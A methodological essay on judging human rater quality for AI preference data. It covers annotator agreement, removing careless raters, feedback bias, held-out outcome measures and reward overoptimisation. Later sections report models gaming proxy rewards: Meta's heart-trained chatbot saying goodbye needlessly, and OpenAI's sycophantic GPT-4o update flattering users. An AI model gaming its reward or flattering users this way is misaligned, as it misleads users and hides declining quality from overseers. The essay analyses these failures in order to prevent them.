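In the TikTok study, the annotators first labelled the same 50 comments. The researchers excluded one annotator who failed the attention checks and another who passed them but barely agreed with the others. The latter's average kappa was 0.13 on whether a comment portrayed immigrants negatively, while the six remaining annotators averaged 0.49 on the next 200 comments. With 50 comments, a kappa between two people has a standard error of roughly 0.15, so the gap was probably not just chance.

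However, no clear cutoff separated acceptable annotators from unacceptable ones. Among the six who stayed, kappa between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.74 on those 200 comments, and one pair reached only 0.22 in the main round. For that round, the researchers divided 950 comments among all 20 possible groups of three annotators, so each pair shared about 190, enough to compare every annotator with every other.

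Inspecting an outlier means finding out which topics they disagree with the others on. One of the six annotators labelled 37% of comments in the main round as anti-immigrant, compared with 16% to 29% for the others. They labelled 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant, compared with 18% to 33% for the others, but were in line with the others on comments cheering for the AfD, a far-right party. A careless annotator would probably have differed on every topic, so this one seems to have had a broader idea of what counts as hostility.

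If many raters disagree, the question may be the cause. In a pilot for the same study, ten annotators answered a single question, whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.175. The researchers found that people disagreed about where criticism of policy becomes hostility to a group, so they asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. Alpha for the combined label was then 0.49 on the 200 shared comments. Some of the rise may be due to the new annotators, whom the researchers had screened.

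A small gap in agreement is a weak reason to drop a rater. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* left out one of six annotators, who agreed with the other five at 0.49, while those five agreed among themselves at 0.56. If these figures are shares of 120 pairs, the standard error of agreement between two people is about 0.05. One rater will always agree least with the others, and removing that person raises the average among the rest even if all six are equally good.

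### Is disagreement noise or a difference in values?

The position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that disagreement between raters is often not a sign of error, although screening by agreement treats it as one. It distinguishes annotation errors, which come from sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or technical faults, from variation that reflects real ambiguity or differences between people. It argues that developers should preserve this variation in preference data.

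The main evidence for this view comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of the individual annotations behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each.

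| Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The researchers had to infer these causes from the text. If one answer has 356 words and the other 53, length is a plausible reason for disagreement, but nobody checked whether the annotators who chose the short answer consistently prefer short ones. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

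*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) tests for consistency more directly, using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It splits the variation in labels into components and finds that individual annotators' stable tendencies contribute a great deal to it, and that certain pairs of annotators regularly agree with each other. Random mistakes would not produce these patterns, but a lasting misunderstanding of the instructions could.

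Ratings also differ between social groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. *Are you sure?* (2025) found that kappa on two content moderation datasets was generally higher within demographic groups than between them.

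Others argue that much of this variation is noise. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues removed comparisons that divided raters because they expected them to add noise to reward model training. As evidence that cleaner data helps, they cite results on a hard set of two-way choices, where reward models trained on three older preference datasets scored no more than 60%, while one trained on the more heavily checked HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so better checking may not explain the whole gap.

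Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that every rating reflects a preference. They would use methods for representing diverse preferences only on answers that pass consistency tests. They recommend fixing the question if people merely understand it differently.

Low agreement within groups gives this side some support. If disagreement came mostly from differences between groups, people in the same group should largely agree. In Ali and colleagues' data, alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. *AltRA-Test* (2026) examined DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and found agreement of 0.14 to 0.25 within 13 demographic groups, against 0.20 for everyone together. Groups can still differ on average, as Ali and colleagues found, but the team can predict little about how a rater will vote from that person's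 group.

Two striking figures in this debate are weaker evidence than they look. Ali and colleagues report that ratings varied in 85% of cases, but they count any difference on a five-point scale, and three people clicking at random would differ 96% of the time. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three answers to a prompt were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking a single winner discards an answer that most people accepted. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that share at random, a majority would still have accepted at least two answers for about 80% of prompts. The study's examples are more persuasive. For instance, Malaysia's independence can reasonably be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when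 Malaysia was formed.

Repeat items can help to separate the two explanations. Suppose raters sometimes reverse their true choice at random, and agree with themselves on a share s of repeats. Two raters with identical preferences would then also agree with each other on a share s. If their true preferences differ on a share d of items, then:

agreement between raters = s − d(2s − 1)

With self-agreement of 80% and agreement between raters of 65%, d is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. Raters disagree on 35% of items, and would still disagree on 20% if they all wanted the same thing. The 25% is roughly an upper limit on differences in values, because it also includes stable misreadings and shortcuts such as choosing the longer answer.

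A low agreement score alone can't show whether a particular rater holds a minority view or is adding noise. *AltRA-Test* points out that choosing raters for the diversity of their labels has the same problem. *NUTMEG* (2025) offers a statistical method that, like Dawid and Skene's, estimates how competent each rater is, but it allows groups to have different true answers. In tests on synthetic and real data, it recovered the groups' separate answers and reduced the influence of spam. However, the team has to know which group each rater belongs to, and raters grouped by age or gender may not share an opinion.

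More ratings per item also help. If opinion is evenly divided, three raters will still be unanimous 25% of the time. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 sets of answers in Community Alignment, which makes it much easier to tell an even split from one dissenting vote.

How a team handles disagreement between raters affects the model trained on their ratings. Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. This is some evidence for keeping dissenting ratings, but the full set also contained about three times as many labels, which may explain part of the difference. Keeping dissenting ratings may not be enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models, even when trained on every annotator's choice, predicted a clear winner almost as confidently when annotators were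 divided over a pair of responses as when they agreed.

### When no two users rate the same item

Ordinary users ask their own questions, so a platform usually has no items that more than one user has rated. Cai and Li propose showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often than a user who clicks at random, even though no two users see the same pair.

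If fully attentive people prefer the stronger model in a share μ of comparisons, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability ½ + η(μ − ½). The platform first estimates μ from a few dozen comparisons judged by its own staff or by language experts. It then guesses how attentiveness is distributed among users, calculates how attentive each user probably is from their choices, and uses those results to improve the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle, much as in Dawid and Skene's method.

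Suppose μ is 0.74, and that 80% of users are attentive (η = 0.98) and the rest are casual (η = 0.2). Attentive users choose the stronger model about 74% of the time and casual users about 55%. After 50 comparisons, the probabilities are:

| Times the user chose the stronger model | Probability that the user is attentive |
|---|---|
| 27 of 50 | 5% |
| 32 of 50 | 76% |
| 37 of 50 | over 99% |

The separate estimate of μ is essential because choices alone can't distinguish inattention from a small difference in model quality. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive but comparing models close in quality (μ = 0.6, η = 1), or mostly inattentive but comparing models far apart in quality (μ = 1, η = 0.2).

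Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, using a reward model in place of human judgement. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices. When μ was 0.74, the trained model beat the original in 64% of comparisons, up from 60% without filtering. Perfect knowledge of each user's attentiveness would have raised this to 67%. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering made no difference.

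Real users would be harder to judge. The tests assumed the same μ for everyone, but someone who asks only simple questions may look casual because the two answers are equally good each time. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account. A user who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's style would also look inattentive, so the method, like screening by agreement, can remove minority tastes. And if the stronger model writes longer answers, someone who always picks the longer one will look very attentive.

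### Raters who share a mistake

Raters can agree perfectly because they make the same mistake. Suppose five raters judge 100 pairs in which one answer is more flattering than the other, and the flattering answer is correct in half of them. Three raters always choose the flattering answer, and the other two are right 90% of the time. The first three have a kappa of 1 with one another, but because they decide every majority vote, the majority is right on only 50 pairs.

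Dawid and Skene's method makes this problem worse because it starts from the majority vote, which gives those three raters an error rate of zero. The two careful raters match the majority on 50 pairs, so the method rates them no better than chance. Further rounds don't change these estimates. A team that screened by agreement would see the two careful raters as outliers and might remove them, even though they were the only ones reading for accuracy.

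AI raters may be especially prone to this. In *TaP*, AI models agreed with one another on more than 90% of comparisons, compared with nearly 80% for people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found a larger gap on a different task, where its measure of excess agreement was 0.199 for two models and 0.036 for two human readers. In the TikTok study, two AI models were each run in two ways, and all four setups flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. The human annotators were themselves divided on this topic, so the models may sometimes have been right, but their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they were.

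An expert who reviews only the items that annotators split on will miss the mistakes that all the annotators share. In the TikTok study, an expert relabelled 39 split comments and 81 unanimous ones without seeing the earlier labels. The expert disagreed with the majority on 11 of the split comments and on 3 (about 4%) of the unanimous ones. If three annotators each made independent mistakes 10% of the time, all three would be wrong on only 0.1% of comments. Either the annotators shared some of their mistakes, or the expert understood the question differently.

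## Deciding whose answers to remove

When a check flags a rater, the team can remove the answers, give them less weight, collect them again or keep them.

| Action | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Remove | The answers contain nothing about what the rater thinks, because a script or chatbot gave them or the rater clicked the same side throughout |
| Give less weight | The rater is partly attentive, the errors are random, and there are enough checks to estimate how attentive the rater is |
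| Ask again | The rater was tired or the question was unclear, and the same person or a replacement can judge the item properly |
| Keep | The only evidence is disagreement with other raters, which may reflect a minority view, or the rated model may have caused the failure |

### Removing and weighting

A cutoff treats everyone as either careful or careless, but most people are somewhere in between. *Controlling for careless responding requires causal justification* (Alsalti, 2025) calls this a problem in itself and mentions weighting answers as an alternative to removing them.

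The effect of removing a rater's answers depends on the rater's attentiveness, η, from earlier sections. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, the best weight for a vote is proportional to η, and with that weight the vote carries about η² as much information as a fully attentive one. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 raters are fully attentive and the other 100 are less so. The table gives the number of fully attentive raters who would provide the same information.

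| Attentiveness of the 100 | Keep all at equal weight | Remove the 100 | Weight by attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 810 | 900 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 846 | 900 | 904 |
| 0.5 | 903 | 900 | 925 |
| 0.8 | 960 | 900 | 964 |

Removing a rater's answers helps only when that rater's attentiveness is below about half the average. Weighting answers by attentiveness is never worse than removal in theory, but it gains little here, and the team would have to estimate each rater's attentiveness from a few noisy checks. A team with few careless raters can reasonably remove the worst and weight the rest equally.

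Weighting doesn't correct errors that raters share. In the opening example, halving the weight of the 200 raters who always chose the flattering answer raises the correct answer's share only from 48% to 53%.

Asking again costs more than removing a rater but keeps the rater in the data. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) cites an experiment in which inattentive participants had to repeat a check until they read it thoroughly, after which the group's answers became more uniform. Removing people with a poor screen can also make the data worse. Voter-file matching did this to Mercer's survey by removing mostly valid respondents.

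### Fixing the rule in advance

The team should write down the checks, the cutoffs and the action for each before anyone sees which model would benefit. Rankings of similar models can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed which model came first on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers.

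Huang and colleagues used an algorithm to find the most influential votes, and an ordinary exclusion rule would be unlikely to remove exactly those. But a team can get a similar effect by trying several rules. Suppose 1,000 raters are evenly split between two models, and a rule removes 100 of them for reasons unrelated to their preferences. The result will typically move by about half a percentage point in either direction. If the team tries five such rules that remove mostly different people and reports the result that most favours its new model, that model's share will rise by 0.6 points on average. This can happen without bad faith, because people easily find a cutoff reasonable when it produces the winner they expected.

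The team should also report the result with and without the removed raters. *Why don't we care more about carelessness?* found, across three studies, that conclusions with and without careless participants differed significantly but unpredictably. The removal rule hardly matters if the two results agree. If they differ, as the harm verdicts did when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered annotators by consistency, the team has to explain why the removed raters answered differently before it can prefer either result.

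### Why removal needs a causal reason

Most guidance tells researchers to exclude careless respondents. Alsalti objects that exclusion is a form of statistical control, like adjusting for age or income, and can create bias as well as remove it. The general point comes from *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification*, which warns that controlling for an unsuitable variable can make an estimate more biased than leaving it out. Whether exclusion helps depends on what caused the carelessness and what it affected.

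Removing careless respondents reduces bias when carelessness affects both variables that a researcher is comparing. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023), in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, found an example in online psychiatric research. Most people report few symptoms, so someone who answers at random appears to have unusually many, and also does badly on any task that requires attention. Among 779 participants, this produced false correlations between symptoms and task behaviour, which disappeared when the researchers excluded careless respondents.

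For example, suppose 900 careful people get 90% of a task right and 10% of them report severe symptoms, with no link between the two. Another 100 people guess, so they get 50% right and report severe symptoms half the time. In the combined data, people who report severe symptoms get 76% right and everyone else gets 88%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from the careless group. Similarly, if a team asks users how satisfied they are and how much time they saved, people who click 5 on everything will make the two answers look more closely related than they are.

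*Careless Responding* (2024) argues that keeping careless participants often produces false or inflated findings of this kind, and that most psychologists underestimate the problem. Alsalti agrees that careless participants must be removed in this situation. In a preprint of the same title, Alsalti, Cummins and Arslan argue that no general rule can cover every case, because carelessness can also play other causal roles.

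When a team compares AI models, the models themselves may make raters careless. A long-winded model may tire its raters, who then rate it differently. Carelessness is then a mediator, a step in the model's effect on its ratings, and removing the tired raters hides part of that effect. A rater may also fail a check partly because the model is dull and partly because they already dislike it. Carelessness is then a collider, a result of two causes, and removing careless raters adds bias by distorting the relationship between those causes.

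### When the output affects who passes

Suppose 100 raters read answers from a dull model, and 50 approve of it and 50 do not. They then take an attention check. Everyone who approves passes, but 15 of the 50 who do not approve have lost patience and fail. Removing those 15 raises approval from 50% to 59% (50 of 85), though nobody changed their mind.

A livelier model with the same 50% approval and no failed checks would lose by nine points. More raters would not help, because the shift depends only on the two pass rates:

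odds of approval after removal = odds before × (pass rate of approvers / pass rate of critics)

Here the odds rise from 1 to 1/0.7, or 1.43, which corresponds to 59%. If approvers and critics both failed 15% of the time, the odds would not change. A reward model trained on the filtered ratings would overestimate how much people like dull answers.

Removing raters can bias the results even when raters compare answers in pairs. Raters who dislike long answers may be the ones who give up on pairs that contain them, and removing those raters would raise the long answers' share of votes.

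Experimenters call this post-treatment bias, because the selection happens after people have received the treatment. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) demonstrated it with a survey experiment on 1,234 people. Everyone read a short biography of a Colorado judge, and a random half also read that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This extra sentence lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale.

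Montgomery and colleagues then analysed only the people whose own politics were close to where they placed the judge's. In this group, the sentence seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. This happened because the sentence made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to the judge after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close without reading it. Selecting people this way undid the random assignment and reversed the result.

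The mistake is common. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 35 had selected cases based on, or adjusted for, something the treatment could have affected. Nineteen of those 35 had dropped cases.

### Protecting the comparison

The team can base removal on checks that raters complete before they see any output from the models under comparison, so that those models cannot affect who passes. Aronow and colleagues point out that the result then applies only to people who can pass the check, but the comparison among them is fair. In a programme that runs for months, the team could use last month's checks to decide who stays, then randomly assign the remaining raters to the new models.

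Early checks cannot detect fatigue that sets in later, so the team still needs checks during the work, but it can use them to shorten sessions or offer breaks instead of removing people. Asking questions first can also change how people respond to later tasks. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, analyse the trade-off between asking before and asking after for questions about respondents' background and attitudes. A plain instructed-response item seems less likely to influence a later preference than a question about politics, though it may make raters more alert than ordinary users would be.

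Comparing failure rates between models can show whether the models affected who passes. If 15% of raters fail after using one model and 5% after using another, they probably did. But removing raters who fail can still bias the comparison when the failure rates are equal. Suppose 100 raters use each model and half of them approve of it. If a dull model makes 30% of its critics fail and a second model makes 30% of its approvers fail, each loses 15 raters, but measured approval becomes 59% for the first and 41% for the second.

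Aronow and colleagues found signs of such a difference when they repeated a survey experiment about a possible nuclear strike. In two versions of the scenario, 6.4% and 7.5% of participants failed a check on what they had read, but women made up 25% of those who failed in the first version and 64% in the second. Each group that failed probably contained only a few dozen people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a team should compare who failed as well as how many. Even then, the groups may differ in something the team did not measure.

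**The main analysis should include everyone originally assigned.** This approach, called intention-to-treat analysis, compares all the raters assigned to one model with all those assigned to another, whether or not they passed later checks. In the example, it restores the correct figure of 50% if the 15 impatient critics still recorded their real opinion.

If those 15 had stopped reading and clicked at random, about half would have approved, and the analysis would give 57.5%. That figure accurately measures the ratings people gave, including the effects of fatigue, but not what they thought of the model. The same problem arises when long answers lead raters to use a chatbot. Their ratings aren't human opinions, but removing these raters may remove a particular kind of critic.

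The team can treat such ratings as missing and calculate the lowest and highest possible results. Approval would be 50% if none of the 15 approved and 65% if all of them did. Montgomery and colleagues describe a way to narrow such a range by following up with some of the people whose answers are missing. With 1,000 raters, 150 of whose answers were missing, the team could ask a random 50 of those 150 raters again after a rest. If all 50 replied, the standard error from this step would be at most about one percentage point of overall approval.

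### Thumbs up, thumbs down and silence

The problem is worse with voluntary feedback, because the rated model's output affects who responds at all. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in only 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues think people have little motivation to interrupt their work.

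A lack of feedback doesn't mean that a user is neutral. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of users' messages, and explains that satisfied users often end the conversation without comment. In Nam and colleagues' data, an AI classifier rated about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. Users may have to complain to get a better answer, but they gain nothing by saying thank you.

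Small changes in who responds can look like large changes in satisfaction. Suppose 100,000 people use a model and half are satisfied. If 0.4% of the satisfied users and 0.8% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs up or thumbs down to match, the team receives 200 thumbs up and 400 thumbs down, which is 33% approval. If a new version ends its answers more warmly, and satisfied users become as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, 200 extra clicks raise approval to 50%, although the number of satisfied users hasn't changed.

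Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows that a model's output can change in this direction. Han and colleagues found that users often left a heart to close a conversation, and that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version they trained hardest on hearts received 28% more hearts. It said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

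The extra goodbyes alone would have raised the number of hearts by about 2%. Most of the increase must have had other causes, such as the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. The number of hearts cannot show whether more users were pleased or whether pleased users had more chances to react.

Calculating the extreme results doesn't help when so few people respond. With 200 thumbs up and 400 thumbs down from 100,000 users, the share who are satisfied could be anything from 0.2% to 99.6%. A team can at least report the number of clicks per conversation and the percentage that are positive for each version. A change in the response rate may mean that a different mix of people is responding.

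A better method is to choose users at random before their conversations begin and ask all of them for a rating afterwards, including those who leave early. The output then cannot affect whom the team asks, though it can still affect who answers. Small trials can achieve high response rates. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations (86.5%) among 11 participants. If 86.5% of a random sample of users replied, the missing answers would leave a range of 13.5 percentage points for a result such as the share of users who were satisfied, before sampling error.

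## Keeping an outcome measure out of training

Even if every user in a random sample replied, the team would learn only how satisfied they were, not whether the answers were right or whether the code still worked a week later. To find out, the team needs a held-out measure, which is an outcome it measures independently of the ratings and keeps out of everything that shapes the model. Suppose in the programme with 1,000 raters, a new version wins 60% of comparisons with the old one, while the share of correct answers falls from 70% to 65%. Without measuring correctness, the team would not know that the new version is worse at its job.

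### Choosing the outcome

| Measure | How the team obtains it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Grades answers to questions with known answers, or runs hidden tests on the model's code | Covers only work with a checkable answer |
| Task completion | Looks up whether the refund arrived or the file opened | Users may have asked for the wrong thing, or given up for unrelated reasons |
| Later report by the same user | Asks a week later what happened | Many users don't reply, and some still don't know |
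| Expert audit | Gives specialists a random sample of answers, enough time and access to sources | Costs a lot, and experts miss errors too |

A pleasant or confident tone does little to raise any of these measures if the team collects them carefully. To measure task completion, the team should inspect the result itself and ignore the model's closing summary. When users report back later, "Did the tax office accept the return?" is a better question than "Are you still happy with the advice?" Auditors should not know which version of the model wrote an answer or how users rated it.

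When auditors miss errors, a fall in accuracy looks smaller than it is. If they catch half of the wrong answers and never reject a right one, a fall from 70% to 65% correct will look like a fall from 85% to 82.5%. The team can roughly estimate what share of errors its auditors miss by planting known errors among the answers they check.

A second satisfaction question is a weak held-out measure because the same person answers it at the same moment, with the same information. Suppose 35 of 100 users get a wrong answer and 25 of them don't notice. Those 25 will probably call the answer accurate and trustworthy as well as helpful. Asking them a week later would work better, because some will have discovered the error by then. Counting how many users come back is also a weak measure, because people may well return to a model that flatters them.

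### Audit tests in schools

For decades, American education researchers have compared a measure that schools are rewarded for with an independent one. Many states reward or penalise schools according to their pupils' scores on a state test. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test, covers the same subjects but has no consequences for pupils or teachers. If pupils have really learned more, both sets of scores should rise.

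In Texas, fourth-grade reading scores rose much faster on the state test than on NAEP, the national assessment. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared scores from 1994 and 1998. Gains on the state test ranged from 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group, while gains on NAEP were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Some of the improvement in Texas was real, and the state's NAEP gains in fourth-grade maths clearly exceeded the national ones. But the state test exaggerated the progress. On that test, Black and Hispanic pupils also appeared to be catching up with white pupils in reading, which NAEP did not confirm. An AI team should likewise break its results down by type of user, since ratings may exaggerate the gain more for some groups than for others.

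Kentucky was an even clearer case, since its fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP, according to Education Week (2008). Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, called the state gains "bogus".

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is hard to prepare for. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover far more material than one pupil could get through. Outside staff usually run it, and it produces no scores for individual pupils or schools. In Texas, by contrast, teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, and the state published each year's questions and then wrote very similar ones. An AI team can copy NAEP by drawing on a wide pool of questions and putting someone outside the training team in charge of the test.

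A gap between scores on two tests does not prove that the audit is right, because the tests may measure different skills. Klein and colleagues also considered whether pupils try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but concluded that this should not distort the gains because any lack of effort would be about the same every year. By the same reasoning, an imperfect held-out measure can still compare two versions of a model fairly if its flaws affect both equally.

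The gap persists, though it now appears smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that state scores outpaced NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years between 2009 and 2024, compared with 0.08 in an earlier study of 2003 to 2005. It also found that only about half of the variation in NAEP's two-year state trends reflected real differences, because NAEP typically tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each subject and grade. State trends are biased but much more precise, and after a statistical correction they sometimes estimated the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP trend did.

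A team can correct satisfaction scores in the same way, by subtracting their usual exaggeration, only if that exaggeration stays roughly constant. If the team trains harder on ratings than before, the correction it worked out from older versions will probably be too small.

### The overoptimisation curve

The standard measurement of this problem in language models comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores, which were the proxy, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

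The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. When the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold reward follows this formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For this method, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β is smaller for larger reward models. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

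| Answers to choose from | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

A team that saw only the proxy score would think choosing from 22,000 answers was best, although choosing from six would do just as well. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In the reinforcement learning runs, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping earlier and did not raise the peak.

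*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the outcome measure. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much additional ratings help. They derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimising further than the data supports therefore gains nothing and may do harm. They tested the dependence on data by selecting among up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and the best gain grew about as slowly as predicted. As the number of comparisons increases from 600 to 300,000, the square root of its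 logarithm rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

In these experiments, an AI model defined what counted as a good answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want. The curve therefore shows only the damage from a reward model that predicts its raters imperfectly, and mistakes that the raters share would add to it. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas might fail for models that can manipulate the reward model, which models in 2022 could not do.

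### How the measure leaks into training

An outcome measure can leak into the optimised signal by the same routes as the ratings, even if nobody decides to train on it.

| Route | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The team adds a correctness score to the reward | Audit with different questions and a different grader |
| Data filter | The team trains only on conversations after which users reported success | Collect the audit reports from other users, and ask about a different outcome |
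| Choice of checkpoint | The team saves a copy of the model every few hours and keeps the one with the best audit score | Choose with a separate set of questions |
| Repeated launch decisions | The team rejects every version with a poor audit score and adjusts the next one | Use fresh cases, or limit what each audit reveals |

It is often a good idea to train on correctness or task completion, which are usually better targets than satisfaction, but the team then needs a different outcome for its audit. An outcome influences the model most when it is used as a reward, because a reward acts on every training update, while each launch decision passes on only a little information. An outcome can also leak into training indirectly. If the same AI grader scores answers in training and in the audit, the model can learn that grader's weaknesses even when the audit questions are new.

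### Meta's heart reactions

In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, Han and colleagues used one reward model both to predict how users would react to versions of a chatbot and as a reward in training. They first tested it on ten earlier versions, none of them trained directly on hearts. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They concluded that it could help to block the release of versions that would receive fewer hearts, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

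| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in live hearts | Average helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 |

The reward model predicted the direction of the change correctly, but a heart was only a proxy for user satisfaction. Some of the aggressive version's extra goodbyes ended conversations needlessly. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times, and the model said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so a rise in its score is weak evidence of better accuracy.

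Hearts rose while helpfulness fell. The paper reports drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. If the Bradley-Terry formula applies, a drop of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the baseline to the aggressive version about 56% of the time. This is evidence that users' reactions can improve while another measure of quality gets worse. But the helpfulness score was not a held-out outcome, because it predicts annotators' opinions and was itself a reward in training.

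A better outcome measure for the study might have been whether users came back. Among new users, each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of replies that received a heart went with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, which was one reason for choosing hearts. This does not show that earning more hearts makes people return, since people who like the chatbot may both give more hearts and keep using it. Comparing how many users of each version came back would have tested this directly, but it would still measure how much people liked the chatbot more than how well it helped them.

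### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday the 27th, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

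The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before launch, the company had the following evidence:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
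| Small live trial, measured by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the expert testers' impressions. It launched the update anyway, citing positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had become part of the reward and were also one of the measures in the live trial, so good ratings in the trial were weak evidence of a better model. Side-by-side preferences were not necessarily part of the reward, but they also measured what users liked. The expert testers were the most independent source of evidence, but OpenAI had no test that could confirm their unease.

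OpenAI has not published the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also contributed in some cases. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when live trials look good. Those tests will remain independent only if developers don't tune each new version until it passes them.

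### How many cases the team needs

To compare the share of correct answers in two versions, the team needs this many cases for each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five.

| Fall in correct answers | Cases per version |
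|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | 350 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 |
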